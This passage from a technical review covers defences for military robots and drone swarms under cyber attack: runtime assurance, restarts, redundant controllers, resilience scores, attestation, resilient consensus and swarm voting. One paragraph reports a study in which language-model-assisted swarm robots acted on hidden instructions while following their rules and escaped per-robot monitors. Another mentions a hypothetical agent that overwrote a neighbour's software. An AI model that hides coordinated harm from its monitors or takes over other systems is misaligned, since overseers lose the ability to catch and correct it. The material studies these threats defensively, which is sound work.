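Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller, which carries out the mission, with a simple one that only has to keep the robot safe. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. A monitor checks the robot's state many times a second and switches control to the simple controller before the complex one can cause an accident. The simple controller may not be able to find a target or follow a road, but engineers can test it far more thoroughly and perhaps prove it correct.

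The hard part is deciding when to switch. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between admissible states, which break no safety rule, and recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the robot in admissible states indefinitely. A drone one metre up and sinking at ten metres per second is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but that state is no longer recoverable. The monitor has to switch while the state is still recoverable.

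For a robot whose motion is roughly linear, an established method finds a set of recoverable states. Let x be a list of numbers that describe how far the robot is from its intended position, speed and angle. The simple controller multiplies x by fixed gains, and the designer finds a matrix P such that the robot is recoverable if:

xᵀPx < 1

The left side is a number, somewhat like energy, that always falls while the simple controller controls the robot. If it starts below 1, it stays below 1, and the monitor only has to compute this number at each step.

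The monitor has to leave more room for an attacker than for an ordinary fault. Suppose a drone is sinking at 5 m/s towards its minimum height and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 2.5 m to stop. If the handover takes 0.2 seconds, the drone sinks another 1 m at its current speed, so the monitor should switch 3.5 m above the minimum. But a compromised controller could accelerate downwards during those 0.2 seconds. At 10 m/s², the drone would sink 1.2 m, reach 7 m/s and need another 4.9 m to stop, so the monitor would have to switch 6.1 m above the minimum.

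None of this helps if the attacker can alter the monitor or the simple controller, so both need protection from the complex software, for example by a microkernel. SERC (2023), a systems engineering research centre funded by the Pentagon, calls a component that monitors and reconfigures a system a "Sentinel", and expects it to be far more secure than the system it protects. The monitor and the simple controller also need true sensor readings, since spoofed signals would mislead them.

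### Restarting from a clean copy

A simple controller can keep a compromised robot safe without removing the attacker. Restarting the robot's software from a trusted copy can also remove the attacker. In *Software Rejuvenation for Safe Operation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues describe "software rejuvenation", in which a computer periodically restores its programs and data from a saved image.

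Abdi and colleagues combine restarts with a simple controller in four steps:

1. A timer on a separate chip restarts the computer, which loads its software from read-only memory.
2. The computer keeps its radio and other outside connections closed while the simple controller stabilises the robot.
3. The computer works out how long the robot would stay safe with an attacker in full control, and sets the timer for the next restart. The chip accepts only one setting per restart, so an attacker can't postpone it later.
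4. The connections open, and the main controller takes over until the timer runs out.

The calculation in step 3 relies on inertia, because even an attacker with full control needs time to move a heavy machine from a safe state to a dangerous one. If a robot stays safe for 2 seconds without control and restarts in 0.5 seconds, it has 1.5 seconds to spare. But the restarted software still has the flaw that let the attacker in. If the attacker breaks in again immediately after each restart, four restarts use up the 2 seconds, even if the attacker never sends a command to the motors.

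An attacker who does send commands leaves less time. If an attacker drives a hovering drone towards a wall for t seconds and the simple controller then brakes, a drone that can accelerate and brake at 5 m/s² travels 5t² metres before it stops. The 0.5-second restart must finish within those t seconds, so the timer can run for at most t − 0.5 seconds.

| Distance to the wall | Longest survivable attack | Longest timer setting |
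|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 3 s | 2.5 s |
| 5 m | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| 1.25 m | 0.5 s | None |

At 5 m from the wall, the drone would spend half its time restarting. At 1.25 m, the simple controller must keep flying the drone, with the radio off, until it moves farther away.

Abdi and colleagues tested their design against mock attacks on a real helicopter with three degrees of freedom and on a simulated temperature controller for a warehouse. Restarts barely disrupt the warehouse, because its temperature changes slowly, but they disrupt an aircraft more. The guarantee assumes that the sensor readings are correct, so it fails if an enemy jams the sensors. The method also doesn't stop someone from intercepting or blocking messages on the network.

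### Resetting a quadcopter every second

In *YOLO*, Arroyo, Ibn Ziad and colleagues reset controllers as often as they safely could, which was every 125 milliseconds for a car's engine controller and every second for a quadcopter's flight controller. On that quadcopter, malware that existed only in working memory would survive for at most a second. This limit comes from the reset schedule, not from measuring recovery after a real break-in.

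Their example of inertia is a drone that keeps gliding after its engine loses power. A drone with wings can do this, but a quadcopter whose motors stop falls nearly 5 m in the first second. Its controller has to restart in much less than a second, or the motors have to hold their last speed during the restart. *FIRED* (2017), an earlier paper on the same method, acknowledges that a quadcopter has less inertia to rely on and that resetting too often can make a vehicle unsafe.

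The method also includes diversification, which changes details of the program at each reset, such as where it keeps its data in memory, so that the same attack won't automatically work again. An attacker then needs time to guess the new layout. Arroyo and colleagues cite one such attack that took at least 29 seconds on a 1.8 GHz computer, and estimate that it would take over four minutes on a typical 200 MHz microcontroller. This would be far too slow against a reset every second. However, the estimate only scales for processor speed, and they acknowledge that some flaws take effect instantly.

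Resets that clear only working memory leave malware in permanent storage. Restoring that storage at every reset isn't practical, because flash memory wears out. It typically survives 10,000 rewrites, so a drone that rewrote it every second would ruin it in less than three hours. Some data must also survive the reset. A quadcopter can calibrate its sensors only on the ground, so after a reset in flight it has to use the old calibration, which an attacker may have altered. Arroyo and colleagues suggest encrypting this data with a new key at each reset or moving it to a different place.

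Designers can also trigger the resets from software or from a cheap external clock. The clock is the better choice because an attacker who controls the software could cancel a software-triggered reset. Either kind of reset doesn't recover stolen video and may not reverse a change the attacker made to a separate motor controller.

### Controllers that fail differently

A robot with a second controller ready can stay under control while the first one restarts. In a common design, three controllers receive the same sensor readings, and a small voting device passes on the middle command. If an attacker takes over one controller, the other two outvote it and keep the robot moving while the compromised controller restarts. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection for Resiliency* (2024) instead describes redundant controllers that take turns, with compromised ones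 cleaned before they rejoin.

Three identical controllers protect well against a broken part but badly against an attack, because the same flaw lets the attacker into all of them. Designers can make them differ in processor, programming language, compiler or memory layout. Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of working on any one version. Against three identical copies, its chance of success is still 10 per cent. If the versions fail independently, the chance that it defeats at least two of them is:

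3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent

Real versions are rarely independent, since they may share a library, a message format or a mistake in the specification. If half of the attacks that work on one version exploit something all three share, the chance rises to nearly 6 per cent. Three different versions also cost more to write, test and update than one.

The US Navy's Office of Naval Research has promoted a design called Byzantine Fault Tolerant++, or BFT++, that relies on inertia more directly (Mertoguno, Craven and colleagues, 2019, *A physics‐based strategy for cyber resilience of CPS*). A Byzantine fault is one in which a component gives wrong or inconsistent answers instead of simply stopping. BFT++ deliberately makes the controllers brittle, so that attacks on them are short-lived and the vehicle's inertia can cover the disruption.

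Brittleness can be useful in a controller, because one that crashes under attack is easier to notice and restart than one that obeys the attacker. Varying the memory layout can make a controller brittle in this sense, since an attack written for one layout will usually crash a program with another. A designer can also send each message to a spare controller after a short delay. If a malicious message crashes the other controllers, the spare hasn't processed it yet and can discard it.

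The Navy's approach suits a ship better than a small drone, because a controller can restart in a fraction of the time a ship takes to change speed, whereas a quadcopter can tip over almost at once. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues, 2022) represents both Simplex and BFT++ in one mathematical framework, even though the two use different timing parameters. In either design, the time without good control has to be shorter than the time the vehicle can stay safe without it.

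Redundancy can protect a robot's position estimate as well as its commands. UMBC's *Continues CPS Operation Under Attacks* describes another Navy-funded project that used a bank of Kalman filters on programmable hardware. The system can keep estimating its state when an attacker has compromised part of that hardware.

### Predictable fallbacks

When a drone loses its radio link, its operators can't tell it what to do, so its designers have to choose a fallback in advance. Every option carries a risk. A drone that hovers is an easy target, and the enemy may capture and study one that lands. If it flies home, it can lead the enemy to its operators, and if it continues its mission, nobody can call it back.

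The Russian drones that Ukrainian jamming sent back and forth responded to each lost link as if it were the first. Suppose such a drone has 20 minutes of battery and needs 8 to reach its target. If each retreat and return takes 3 minutes, four rounds of jamming use up the 12 spare minutes. A drone that counted its retreats could try another route after the first one, or land in friendly territory while it still had enough power.

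An unpredictable drone would be harder to exploit, but friendly soldiers must be able to predict where it will go. One reasonable solution is to choose a different fallback for each mission and tell only the units that need to know. For example, the drone might fly to one of several meeting points well away from its operators. An enemy who captured it and read its instructions would then learn only that flight's plan.

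An enemy can turn other recovery mechanisms against a robot in much the same way. An attacker who can crash a program at will can keep it restarting, and one who can push a truck to the edge of its safe limits can keep the simple controller in charge. The truck would be safe but might never arrive, so a measure of resilience has to include whether the robot completes its mission as well as whether it stays safe.

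### Testing a robot like a piece of metal

*To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* (Kott and Linkov, 2021) argues that engineers can't assume an extra security mechanism makes a system more resilient, because it may give attackers a new way in or interfere with existing mechanisms. The paper takes materials testing as its model. Engineers measure how well a metal part resists fatigue by bending it repeatedly under a known load until it breaks. Similarly, testers could have a robot carry out a representative mission under a known cyber attack, then repeat it under a stronger one, and record how much of the mission it accomplishes each time.

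The score they tentatively propose is the average of the robot's functionality F, meaning how well it performs at each moment, over a mission of length T:

R = (area under the curve of F from 0 to T) / (F(0) × T)

An unaffected robot scores 1. A truck that should drive at 60 km/h for ten minutes, but spends four of them at 30 km/h, scores 0.8. A truck that stops for two minutes and drives normally for the other eight also scores 0.8, although it would probably be worse off in an ambush.

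Kott and Linkov also suggest ways to check any such score. Repeating a test should give about the same result, and similar missions should give similar results. Much better defences should raise the score, and much stronger attacks should lower it. If one of these checks fails and nobody can explain why, the scoring method is suspect.

### Malware against bonware

The US Army Research Laboratory's project Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience (QMoCR) tries to explain the shape of the curve as well as the area under it. *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience* (2023) treats a vehicle under attack as a contest between malware and "bonware", the project's name for everything, physical or digital, that helps the vehicle resist and recover. If A(t) is how much of the mission the vehicle has accomplished by time t, functionality is the rate at which A grows. For a truck that has to cover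 a distance, F is simply its speed. The model is:

dF/dt = (F_N − F) × B − F × M

F_N is normal functionality, M is the strength of the malware and B is the strength of the bonware. In each short interval, the malware removes a fraction of the functionality that remains, and the bonware restores a fraction of what is missing.

If M and B stay constant, F eventually settles at the level where the two effects cancel. To find this level, F*, set dF/dt to zero:

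0 = (F_N − F*) × B − F* × M

F* × (B + M) = F_N × B

F* = F_N × B / (B + M)

Take a truck that normally drives at 60 km/h, with M = 0.02 and B = 0.06 per second. It settles at 60 × 0.06 / 0.08 = 45 km/h. At that speed, the malware removes 0.02 × 45 = 0.9 km/h every second, and the bonware restores 0.06 × 15 = 0.9 km/h. The speed on the way there is:

F(t) = 45 + 15 × e^(−0.08t)

The truck has slowed to about 50.5 km/h after 12.5 seconds. In ten minutes it covers about 7.55 km instead of 10 km, so R is about 0.76. Doubling both M and B would leave the final speed at 45 km/h, but the truck would reach it in half the time.

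Real attacks and repairs happen in bursts. *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove, 2023) therefore uses a second version of the model, in which malware and bonware each have a certain probability of succeeding at every step, and the effect of each success varies randomly in size. After the first five seconds, the average of 10,000 simulated runs stayed within 0.01 of the smooth curve. A single mission can still differ greatly from the average.

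### A truck with a stuck fan

*An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a test bed built to produce data for the model, because enough runs with a real vehicle would have been far too expensive. The team connected real control units from PASTA, a Toyota test bed for car security, to a simulated six-wheeled military vehicle in the Unity game engine. An automated driver steered the vehicle along a 151 km course with roads, hills and open ground.

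Army software called the Active Defense Framework passed messages between the simulation and the CAN bus that links a vehicle's control units. Because every message went through the software, researchers could use it to inject, alter or block messages, as an attacker on the bus might.

For the published runs, Ellis and colleagues attacked one simulated control unit instead of the messages on the bus. The unit switches the engine's cooling fan on and off. The fan uses about 50 horsepower, which reduces the torque available at the wheels by about a quarter. Without using actual malware, they imitated an infection that prevented the unit from turning the fan off. The bonware monitored the engine's temperature, waited to see whether the problem would pass, and then reinstalled the unit's firmware, which took the unit offline for 20 seconds.

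Each run lasted 800 seconds, and the two differed in when the attack began.

| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | 283 s | 619 s |
| Malware takes effect, according to the model | 307 s | 669 s |
| Recovery begins, according to the model | 408 s | 774 s |
| Fuel efficiency lost while the attack had an effect | 10.76% | 11.42% |
| Estimated M | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Estimated B | 0.048 | 0.046 |

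The estimates of M and B are nearly identical in the two runs, which is an encouraging sign that the results are repeatable, though two runs of the same attack are very few. Recovery began 125 seconds after the first attack and 155 seconds after the second, and reinstalling the firmware can account for only 20 seconds of each delay. Faster detection would therefore have helped more than faster reinstallation, although a detector that waits less will raise more false alarms. These times are approximate because the researchers averaged the data over 72 seconds before fitting the model.

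The size of the loss is harder to interpret. If M is a rate per second, 0.008 acting for 105 seconds would reduce functionality to 43 per cent of normal in the second run, and the average loss over that time would be about a third. The directly measured loss was only 11.42 per cent. The fitted rates may use another unit of time. If they don't, the model implies a much more serious attack than the fuel data do.

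### What a score can establish

Fuel efficiency is also a poor measure of whether a truck has accomplished its mission. A supply truck that arrives on time with slightly less fuel has probably done its job. Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021), in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, mention a military simulation in which one attack halved a system's performance without significantly affecting the mission. Ellis and colleagues planned to add other measures of performance and repeat the experiments with an actual military vehicle. *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark for Silent-Watch Operation of Electrified Ground-Platform Power Architectures* (2026) focused on one task, silent watch, in which a vehicle runs its equipment with the engine off.

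A score also depends on the attack. In the 60 km/h example, tripling M from 0.02 to 0.06 lowers R from 0.76 to 0.51, even though the truck's defences are unchanged. Ligo and colleagues, two of whom had earlier proposed a score based on area, make the same criticism of such scores. B describes the defence alone, which is a good reason to estimate it separately from M.

The data may not allow this. Using a version of the model in which M and B change steadily over time, Weisman and colleagues generated artificial data from known values and then tried to recover those values. The fitted curve matched the data well, but the estimated rate of change was nearly 80 times too large for M and more than 120 times too large for B. The truck's model has fewer unknowns and may be easier to fit, but a close fit still doesn't show that the estimate of B is right.

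A real enemy does not have a fixed M either. The truck model assumes that the malware has no effect once recovery begins. An attacker who still had access could infect the fan unit again as soon as it came back online, or wait for a steep climb, when the engine needed all its power. A patient attacker might keep the temperature just inside the range that the bonware accepts. A score therefore holds only for the attacks and mission in the test, as do the scores of defenders in simulated office networks.

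Ligo and colleagues propose plotting functionality against the attacker's cumulative effort instead of time. Testers could then compare two robots after the same amount of effort, even if one attack took an hour and the other a week. This would be fairer, but effort is hard to measure. An hour of an expert's work isn't the same as an hour of a beginner's, and an attack that took months to develop may take almost no effort to use again.

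### Red teams, experts and repeated trials

| Method | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scoring | A rank or probability for each risk | Experts are often overconfident, and seldom assess recovery |
| Modelling and simulation | The effect of known attacks on a mission | The results depend on assumptions about threats and connections |
| Wargame | A comparison of strategies for attack and defence | Players have to guess how the enemy will behave |
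| Red team | Working attacks on a real system | The results depend on the team's skill, and the exercise usually happens once |
| Area under the curve (R) | One number for the whole mission, including recovery | It mixes the strength of the attack with the quality of the defence |
| Fitted M and B | Separate numbers for attack and defence | Very different values may fit the same data |

Expert scoring is cheap and can begin before the robot is built, but experts can be badly wrong, as Boeing's engineers were about the Little Bird's security. Ligo and colleagues consider expert estimates useful mainly as a first guess to update with data.

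Kott and Linkov call red teams very important but say they don't provide measurements. Ligo and colleagues add that a single exercise doesn't support statistical conclusions, and that testers concentrate on breaking in and on detection and pay little attention to recovery. Many exercises do neglect recovery, but DARPA's quadcopter test also showed how quickly the operator could restart the camera software.

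The two approaches work better together. A red team can find attacks that the designers of a test bed would not have thought of, and engineers can then replay each one many times. Repetition matters because a robot that recovers in all of 20 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 trials without a failure, which is realistic on a simulator but hardly realistic with a real truck.

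SERC wants testable requirements for the mechanisms that make a system resilient, and a buyer could base them on repeated trials. A contract might require a drone to regain stable flight within half a second of a specified attack in 300 consecutive simulated trials, followed by a smaller number of real flights to check the simulator. The buyer would also need to keep paying the red team for new attacks, because a supplier that knew every attack in advance could design the drone to withstand those and few others.

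## How can robots protect one another without spreading the damage?

A drone that detects a false satellite signal can warn its neighbours, and a truck can send a clean copy of its software to another truck whose software is damaged. But an attacker who controls one robot can use the same links to send false warnings or malware to the rest, as the Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's robots showed. Designers therefore have to decide how far each robot should rely on its neighbours' reports and how much those neighbours may change its software.

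### Checking a neighbour's software

Attestation is a check by which one device proves to another that it runs the expected software. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) calls the device that checks the verifier and the device under examination the prover. Two drones can check each other by taking turns in these roles. Frolikov, Prapty and Kim (2025), in *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)*, describe the usual exchange:

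1. The verifier sends a challenge, typically a new random number.
2. The prover computes a short fingerprint of its program memory and the challenge, and authenticates it with a secret key.
3. The verifier checks that the report is genuine and that the fingerprint matches the approved software.

The new number prevents a compromised drone from reusing a report it made while it was clean. The key must be out of reach of the drone's ordinary software, because malware that could read it could forge a report. Many designs therefore keep it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a suitable chip at 20 to 80 US cents in bulk.

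Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues fitted a TPM to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot (*Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, 2026). The robot had to prove its identity before it could join the network, which added 314 milliseconds to its start-up. This check can keep out an unknown robot or a copy of a friendly one, but it can't detect malware that arrives later.

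Repeating the check during a mission is harder for the small processors inside sensors and motors. Frolikov and colleagues report that an 8 MHz processor needs about 450 milliseconds to fingerprint 4 kilobytes of memory, a long interruption for a processor that controls a motor. One version of their system, TRAIN, adds hardware that records when the program memory last changed. The processor then reports only that short record, which takes about 30 milliseconds.

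### What a correct report can miss

An attacker can take over a program without altering its stored code, by making it run its own instructions in an order its programmers never intended, so the code's fingerprint still matches. *DIAT* (Abera, Bahmani and colleagues, 2019) tries to detect such attacks by recording the path a program takes through its code and sending a summary with the data. The receiving drone checks whether the program could legitimately have taken that path.

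Checking every program this way would be too slow. On a common flight controller, reporting on all 13 programs that typically run while the drone produces a new satellite position would take nearly 40 seconds. Abera and colleagues therefore check only the programs that handle the data in question. For a satellite position, that is one program, which takes 835 milliseconds to report on and 849 to verify. If verification starts only after the report is finished, a drone flying at 15 m/s covers about 25 metres during the check. The researchers demonstrated several drones flying in formation while checking each other's code, but drones flying close together would need faster checks or more space between them.

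The method still misses attacks that change a number in a calculation without changing the program's path. It also can't detect spoofed satellite signals, so a drone may send its neighbours a false position with a valid report attached.

Malware can also evade detection by infecting a robot after one check and erasing itself before the next. TRAIN's record exposes this, because erasing the malware also changes the program memory. An attacker can also exploit the delay between checks on different robots in a group. If the attacker infects drone A just after it passes its check, and drone B passes a few seconds later, the verifier wrongly concludes that both are clean.

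TRAIN reduces this risk by having all devices run the check at nearly the same moment. Frolikov and colleagues give the example of a network 10,000 links deep, with a delay of one millisecond per link. The first and last checks would be 10 seconds apart without coordination, but only about one millisecond apart with TRAIN's timers.

TRAIN offers no protection against an enemy who captures a robot and opens it. Hsu and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that relies on such an attack taking time. Each device regularly sends its neighbours a short message, and the neighbours report any device whose messages stop. On a battlefield, jamming or a hill would also block the messages, so the neighbours would often raise false alarms.

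### Checking a whole swarm

A verifier would take too long to check thousands of robots one by one. *SEDA*, by Brasser, Ibrahim and colleagues, presented the first attestation scheme for swarms in 2015. The scheme arranges the devices in a tree. Each device checks those directly below it, combines the results and passes them up, so the verifier receives a single report.

The time then depends mainly on the number of levels, which grows much more slowly than the number of devices. Hsu and colleagues simulated 100,000 devices, using delays they had measured on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that needed about 0.53 seconds for its own check. The whole swarm took 3.2 seconds when each device had two others below it, 2.1 seconds with four and 1.7 seconds with eight. These simulated times may be optimistic, because a separate test of a single chain took 5.3 seconds for only five levels, and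 the swarm with two devices below each one would have 17.

Frolikov and colleagues simulated between 10 and 1,000,000 devices. When every device had a direct link to the verifier, the check took 343 milliseconds regardless of the number of devices. Their physical prototype had three circuit boards.

A compromised robot in the middle of a tree could refuse to pass on reports from the robots below it. TRAIN counters this by handling its messages in a protected part of each device that malware can't reach. But TRAIN assumes that the network stays connected and that message routes don't change during the check. Drones move constantly, and an enemy will try to jam them. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) warns that unreliable links threaten attestation and that the keys may be hard to manage at scale. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems'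 Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) suggests that drone swarms could use PADS, a scheme designed for networks whose layout changes often.

### Agreeing despite false reports

Because attestation can miss a hostile robot, the others also need a way to limit its influence. Suppose a group of drones must agree on a common heading. One drone's own heading is 12 degrees, and its four neighbours report 10, 11, 13 and 90. The last value is false. If the drone takes a plain average, it gets:

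(12 + 10 + 11 + 13 + 90) / 5 = 27.2 degrees

One robot sending false values has turned the drone by more than 15 degrees. A widely used filter called W-MSR prevents this without identifying that robot. The designer chooses a number F, the maximum number of hostile robots the group should tolerate. Each drone then discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below its own, and averages the rest with its own value.

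With F = 1, the drone discards 90 and 10, which leaves:

(12 + 11 + 13) / 3 = 12 degrees

The drone has discarded a correct value along with the false one, but this does little harm. All the uncompromised drones repeat this step until they agree. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) explains that they are guaranteed to settle on one value within the range of their own starting values, whatever the hostile robots send. A hostile robot that reports 12.5 can still shift the result, but only within that range.

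The guarantee requires enough links between robots. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) shows that it is sufficient for the network to be "(F+1, F+1)-robust" at all times. For F = 1, this means that in any two non-overlapping groups of robots, either every robot in one group has at least two neighbours outside that group, or at least two robots across both groups have at least two neighbours outside their own group.

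Two clusters of drones joined by a single radio link fail this test. The drone at each end of the link receives only one value from the other cluster, and the filter discards that value if it is the most extreme. If one cluster starts at 10 degrees and the other at 20, they will never agree, even though no drone is sending false values.

Checking the condition is also hard, because a swarm of 18 drones contains about 193 million pairs of separate groups and the links change as the drones move. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) notes that this check is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. A designer can avoid the search by building a network whose robustness is already proven. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* shows how to do this with the fewest possible links, but a moving swarm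 must keep those links intact.

### Too many liars, or one posing as many

The filter can fail if F is too low. Suppose the neighbour that reported 13 is also hostile and now reports 90. With F = 1, the drone discards one of the two false values and the honest 10, then averages 11, 12 and 90 to get about 37.7 degrees. Setting F to 2 removes both false values but also 10 and 11, so the drone is left with only its own heading of 12. A higher F is therefore useful only with more links between robots, and even a group in which every robot can reach every other can tolerate only a minority of hostile members.

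An attacker may not need to capture a second drone, because one transmitter could send both false headings in a Sybil attack, where one robot pretends to be several. An army can defend well against this by registering a separate key for each robot before the mission, so that the attacker would have to steal a key for each false identity. Unitree's robots shared built-in keys, which would not have given this protection.

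Robots can also use physical evidence about who is transmitting. If two supposed drones claim to be 200 metres apart but their signals always arrive from the same direction, they are probably one machine. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* describes earlier work that used physical evidence to judge which robots to trust in flocks with spoofed members. These methods may need fewer links than the filter, because a robot can give less weight to one suspicious neighbour instead of discarding extreme values regardless of who sent them.

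In *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) applied trust to drones' observations. Their method combines observations from several drones and could detect malicious ones, but they tested it on simulated data. Trust can also be misplaced, since a patient attacker can behave well until the other drones rely on it.

### Voting a robot out

Filtering limits a hostile robot's influence but leaves it in the group. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a swarm that can expel members by vote. The robots share a blockchain, a record that each robot keeps a copy of and no single robot can rewrite. A program stored on the blockchain counts the votes the same way for everyone.

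The robots had to estimate what share of a floor was white, and the right answer was 25 per cent. An earlier method, by Strobel and colleagues, rewarded robots whose estimates were within 10 percentage points of the group's average and gradually stopped the rest from reporting. Zakir and colleagues found that this method failed when half of an eight-robot swarm was hostile from the start and honest robots joined later. The hostile robots reported zero, which lowered the average. Once it fell below 15 per cent, the system rejected honest reports of 25 per cent as outliers. Cleverer attackers reported 9 points below the average, so the system always accepted their estimates.

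In the new system, each robot judges the others by its private criteria and submits a list of suspects. The group expels any robot that appears on at least half the lists. A newcomer can't vote until it has supplied a minimum number of valid estimates, which the researchers set at 1 or 10.

The length of that waiting period made a large difference in one simulation, where the researchers repeatedly added hostile robots to a healthy swarm of 12, letting in two more for every robot expelled. Even with the longer wait, hostile robots at times made up 80 per cent of the swarm, but most of them couldn't vote yet, and their share fell below a third after the researchers stopped adding them. With the shorter wait, the hostile robots voted out the honest ones, and the shared record could then stop working altogether.

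Even with the longer wait, the system expelled some honest robots along with the hostile ones. The physical test was small, with eight robots in an arena of one square metre and one run for each of four settings. In the simulation, routine checks took place about every eight minutes, too rarely for most drone missions. The limit on new arrivals was built into the experiment, and a real swarm would need some way to enforce it. Expulsion also only cuts a robot off from the group's decisions, so an expelled hostile drone can still fly into the others.

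Voting works best when a hostile robot behaves differently from the rest, but an attacker can avoid standing out by dividing the harm among many robots. Each drone in a patrol might have permission to leave its sector to recharge, but if they all leave at once, the road is unwatched. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) studied this kind of attack on reconnaissance swarms that use language models. Each robot still followed its rules while acting on hidden instructions, so monitors on individual robots missed the attack. A monitor that combined evidence from the whole swarm detected it and identified the robots involved. That monitor also gave no false all-clears when jamming blocked messages, whereas an ordinary central monitor gave several.

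### Eighteen drones with malware on board

The third CAGE challenge is the most direct public test of robots defending one another. The first two challenges used a small office network, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), but the third simulates 18 drones that relay messages for people on the ground. An attacker has hidden malware in every drone at the factory, and the defenders can't remove it completely. At each step, the malware has a 5 per cent chance of becoming active on a random drone. It can then take over neighbouring drones, flood them with traffic, block their messages or listen in.

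Each drone has a defensive program that can remove an intruder before it gains full control, block traffic from a suspect drone, or retake a neighbouring drone from the malware. The simulator deducts one point for each message that fails or the malware intercepts. Over 500 steps, the score can range from 0 to −9,000. If the malware takes over every drone, the simulator counts all later messages as lost.

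*Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) compared simple rules, learned defenders and a set of rules written by experts. The last column of the table shows each score divided by 9,000, a rough estimate of the share of messages lost.

| Defence | Average score | Messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8,292 | 92% |
| Learned, without messages between defenders | −7,618 | 85% |
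| Each drone only removes intruders from itself | −7,397 | 82% |
| Learned, with messages between defenders | −6,745 | 75% |
| Expert rules on all 18 drones | −1,578 | 18% |
| Expert rules on 7 drones, learned defenders on 11 | −1,488 | 17% |
| No malware, for comparison | −355 | 4% |

Under the expert rules, each healthy drone broadcasts its own number, called a canary, at every step. Malware that takes over a drone also removes its defensive program, so the broadcasts stop. The neighbours notice, warn the others and try to block the infected drone and take it back. These rules led the challenge's preliminary ranking in July 2023.

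Defenders that took back drones at random, without good information, scored −8,310, about the same as no defence, and each attempt used up some of the network's capacity. The mixed team's lead over the expert rules is small compared with the variation between runs, but it is probably real because Hicks and colleagues averaged 1,000 runs for each. The learned defenders in that team had trained alongside the expert ones, which suggests that learning was most useful once people had supplied a good strategy.

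The canaries' task is easy in the simulation because the malware never imitates them. A real attacker could keep broadcasting the number of a drone it had taken over, or send false warnings about healthy ones. Hicks and colleagues expect attackers to try such tactics and propose training against them. The scores in their study therefore call for the same caution as those of the office-network defenders that Rice and colleagues tested against a harsher attacker.

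The simulator also lets a healthy drone take control of another by radio. On a real swarm, an attacker who gained that power could use it against every drone, so the designers would have to protect it better than anything else on board. A safer design might let neighbours request that an infected drone restart from a clean copy of its software stored on board. An attacker could then disrupt the swarm with needless restarts but couldn't install anything.

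### Protecting systems outside the group

In most of these experiments, the robots protect their own group. The CAGE drones also protect outsiders indirectly, because people on the ground depend on their messages. Both the people and the drones are simulated.

A robot could help a base or convoy more directly by monitoring the radio traffic around it. When Gonzales and colleagues flooded their test network with forged disconnection messages, every device lost its link and the TurtleBot3 veered off its path. Attestation couldn't have prevented this, because the robot's software was intact. Ordinary network monitoring recorded nothing useful because no connection was left to measure. A separate computer that only listened to the radio channel detected the attack and raised an alarm. A drone above a convoy could carry a similar receiver, though the test involved one ground robot, and the listening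 computer was not part of the robot.

Robots will also ask outside systems for access, and those systems need protection from a compromised robot. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied an emergency vehicle that asks a traffic light for right of way. They suggest that the same method would suit a driverless vehicle asking a checkpoint to raise its barrier. The roadside computer checks the vehicle's identity and also needs recent evidence that its own software is intact. It grants the request only if both of these margins are at least zero:

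response margin = time until the vehicle arrives − time taken to decide

freshness margin = greatest acceptable age of the evidence − its age at the decision

Suppose a truck is 100 metres from a barrier and moving at 10 m/s, so it will arrive in 10 seconds. The checkpoint's computer last proved its integrity 8 seconds before the request and takes 3 seconds to decide, which leaves a response margin of 7 seconds. But by the time it decides, the proof is 11 seconds old. If the limit is 10 seconds, the freshness margin is −1 second and the barrier stays down.

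The researchers combined a driving simulator with real security hardware. When their model ignored the hardware's behaviour, it approved every combination of distance, speed and evidence age they examined. When it included the measured behaviour, it approved only three quarters, and all the refusals were due to old evidence. More frequent checks would reduce these refusals without new hardware. However, the study focused on the roadside computer's integrity, and its vehicle check doesn't cover an approved vehicle with replaced firmware. A base would need to solve that problem before relying on the method to keep out a compromised truck.

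The Cambridge Consultants agents protected messages between simulated military vehicles. In a convoy, a scout drone could add an independent view of where each truck is, which the trucks can't get from one another's messages. If a truck reported a position 300 metres from where the drone's camera showed it, the others could stop relying on its reports until someone had checked the truck. The drone wouldn't need any control over the trucks to do this. An enemy who took over the drone could therefore send false warnings and delay the convoy, but couldn't use it to overwrite the trucks' software the way the agent in De Lucia and colleagues' hypothetical timeline overwrote its neighbour's.

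## What do the rules require, and who may authorise a robot's cyber defence?

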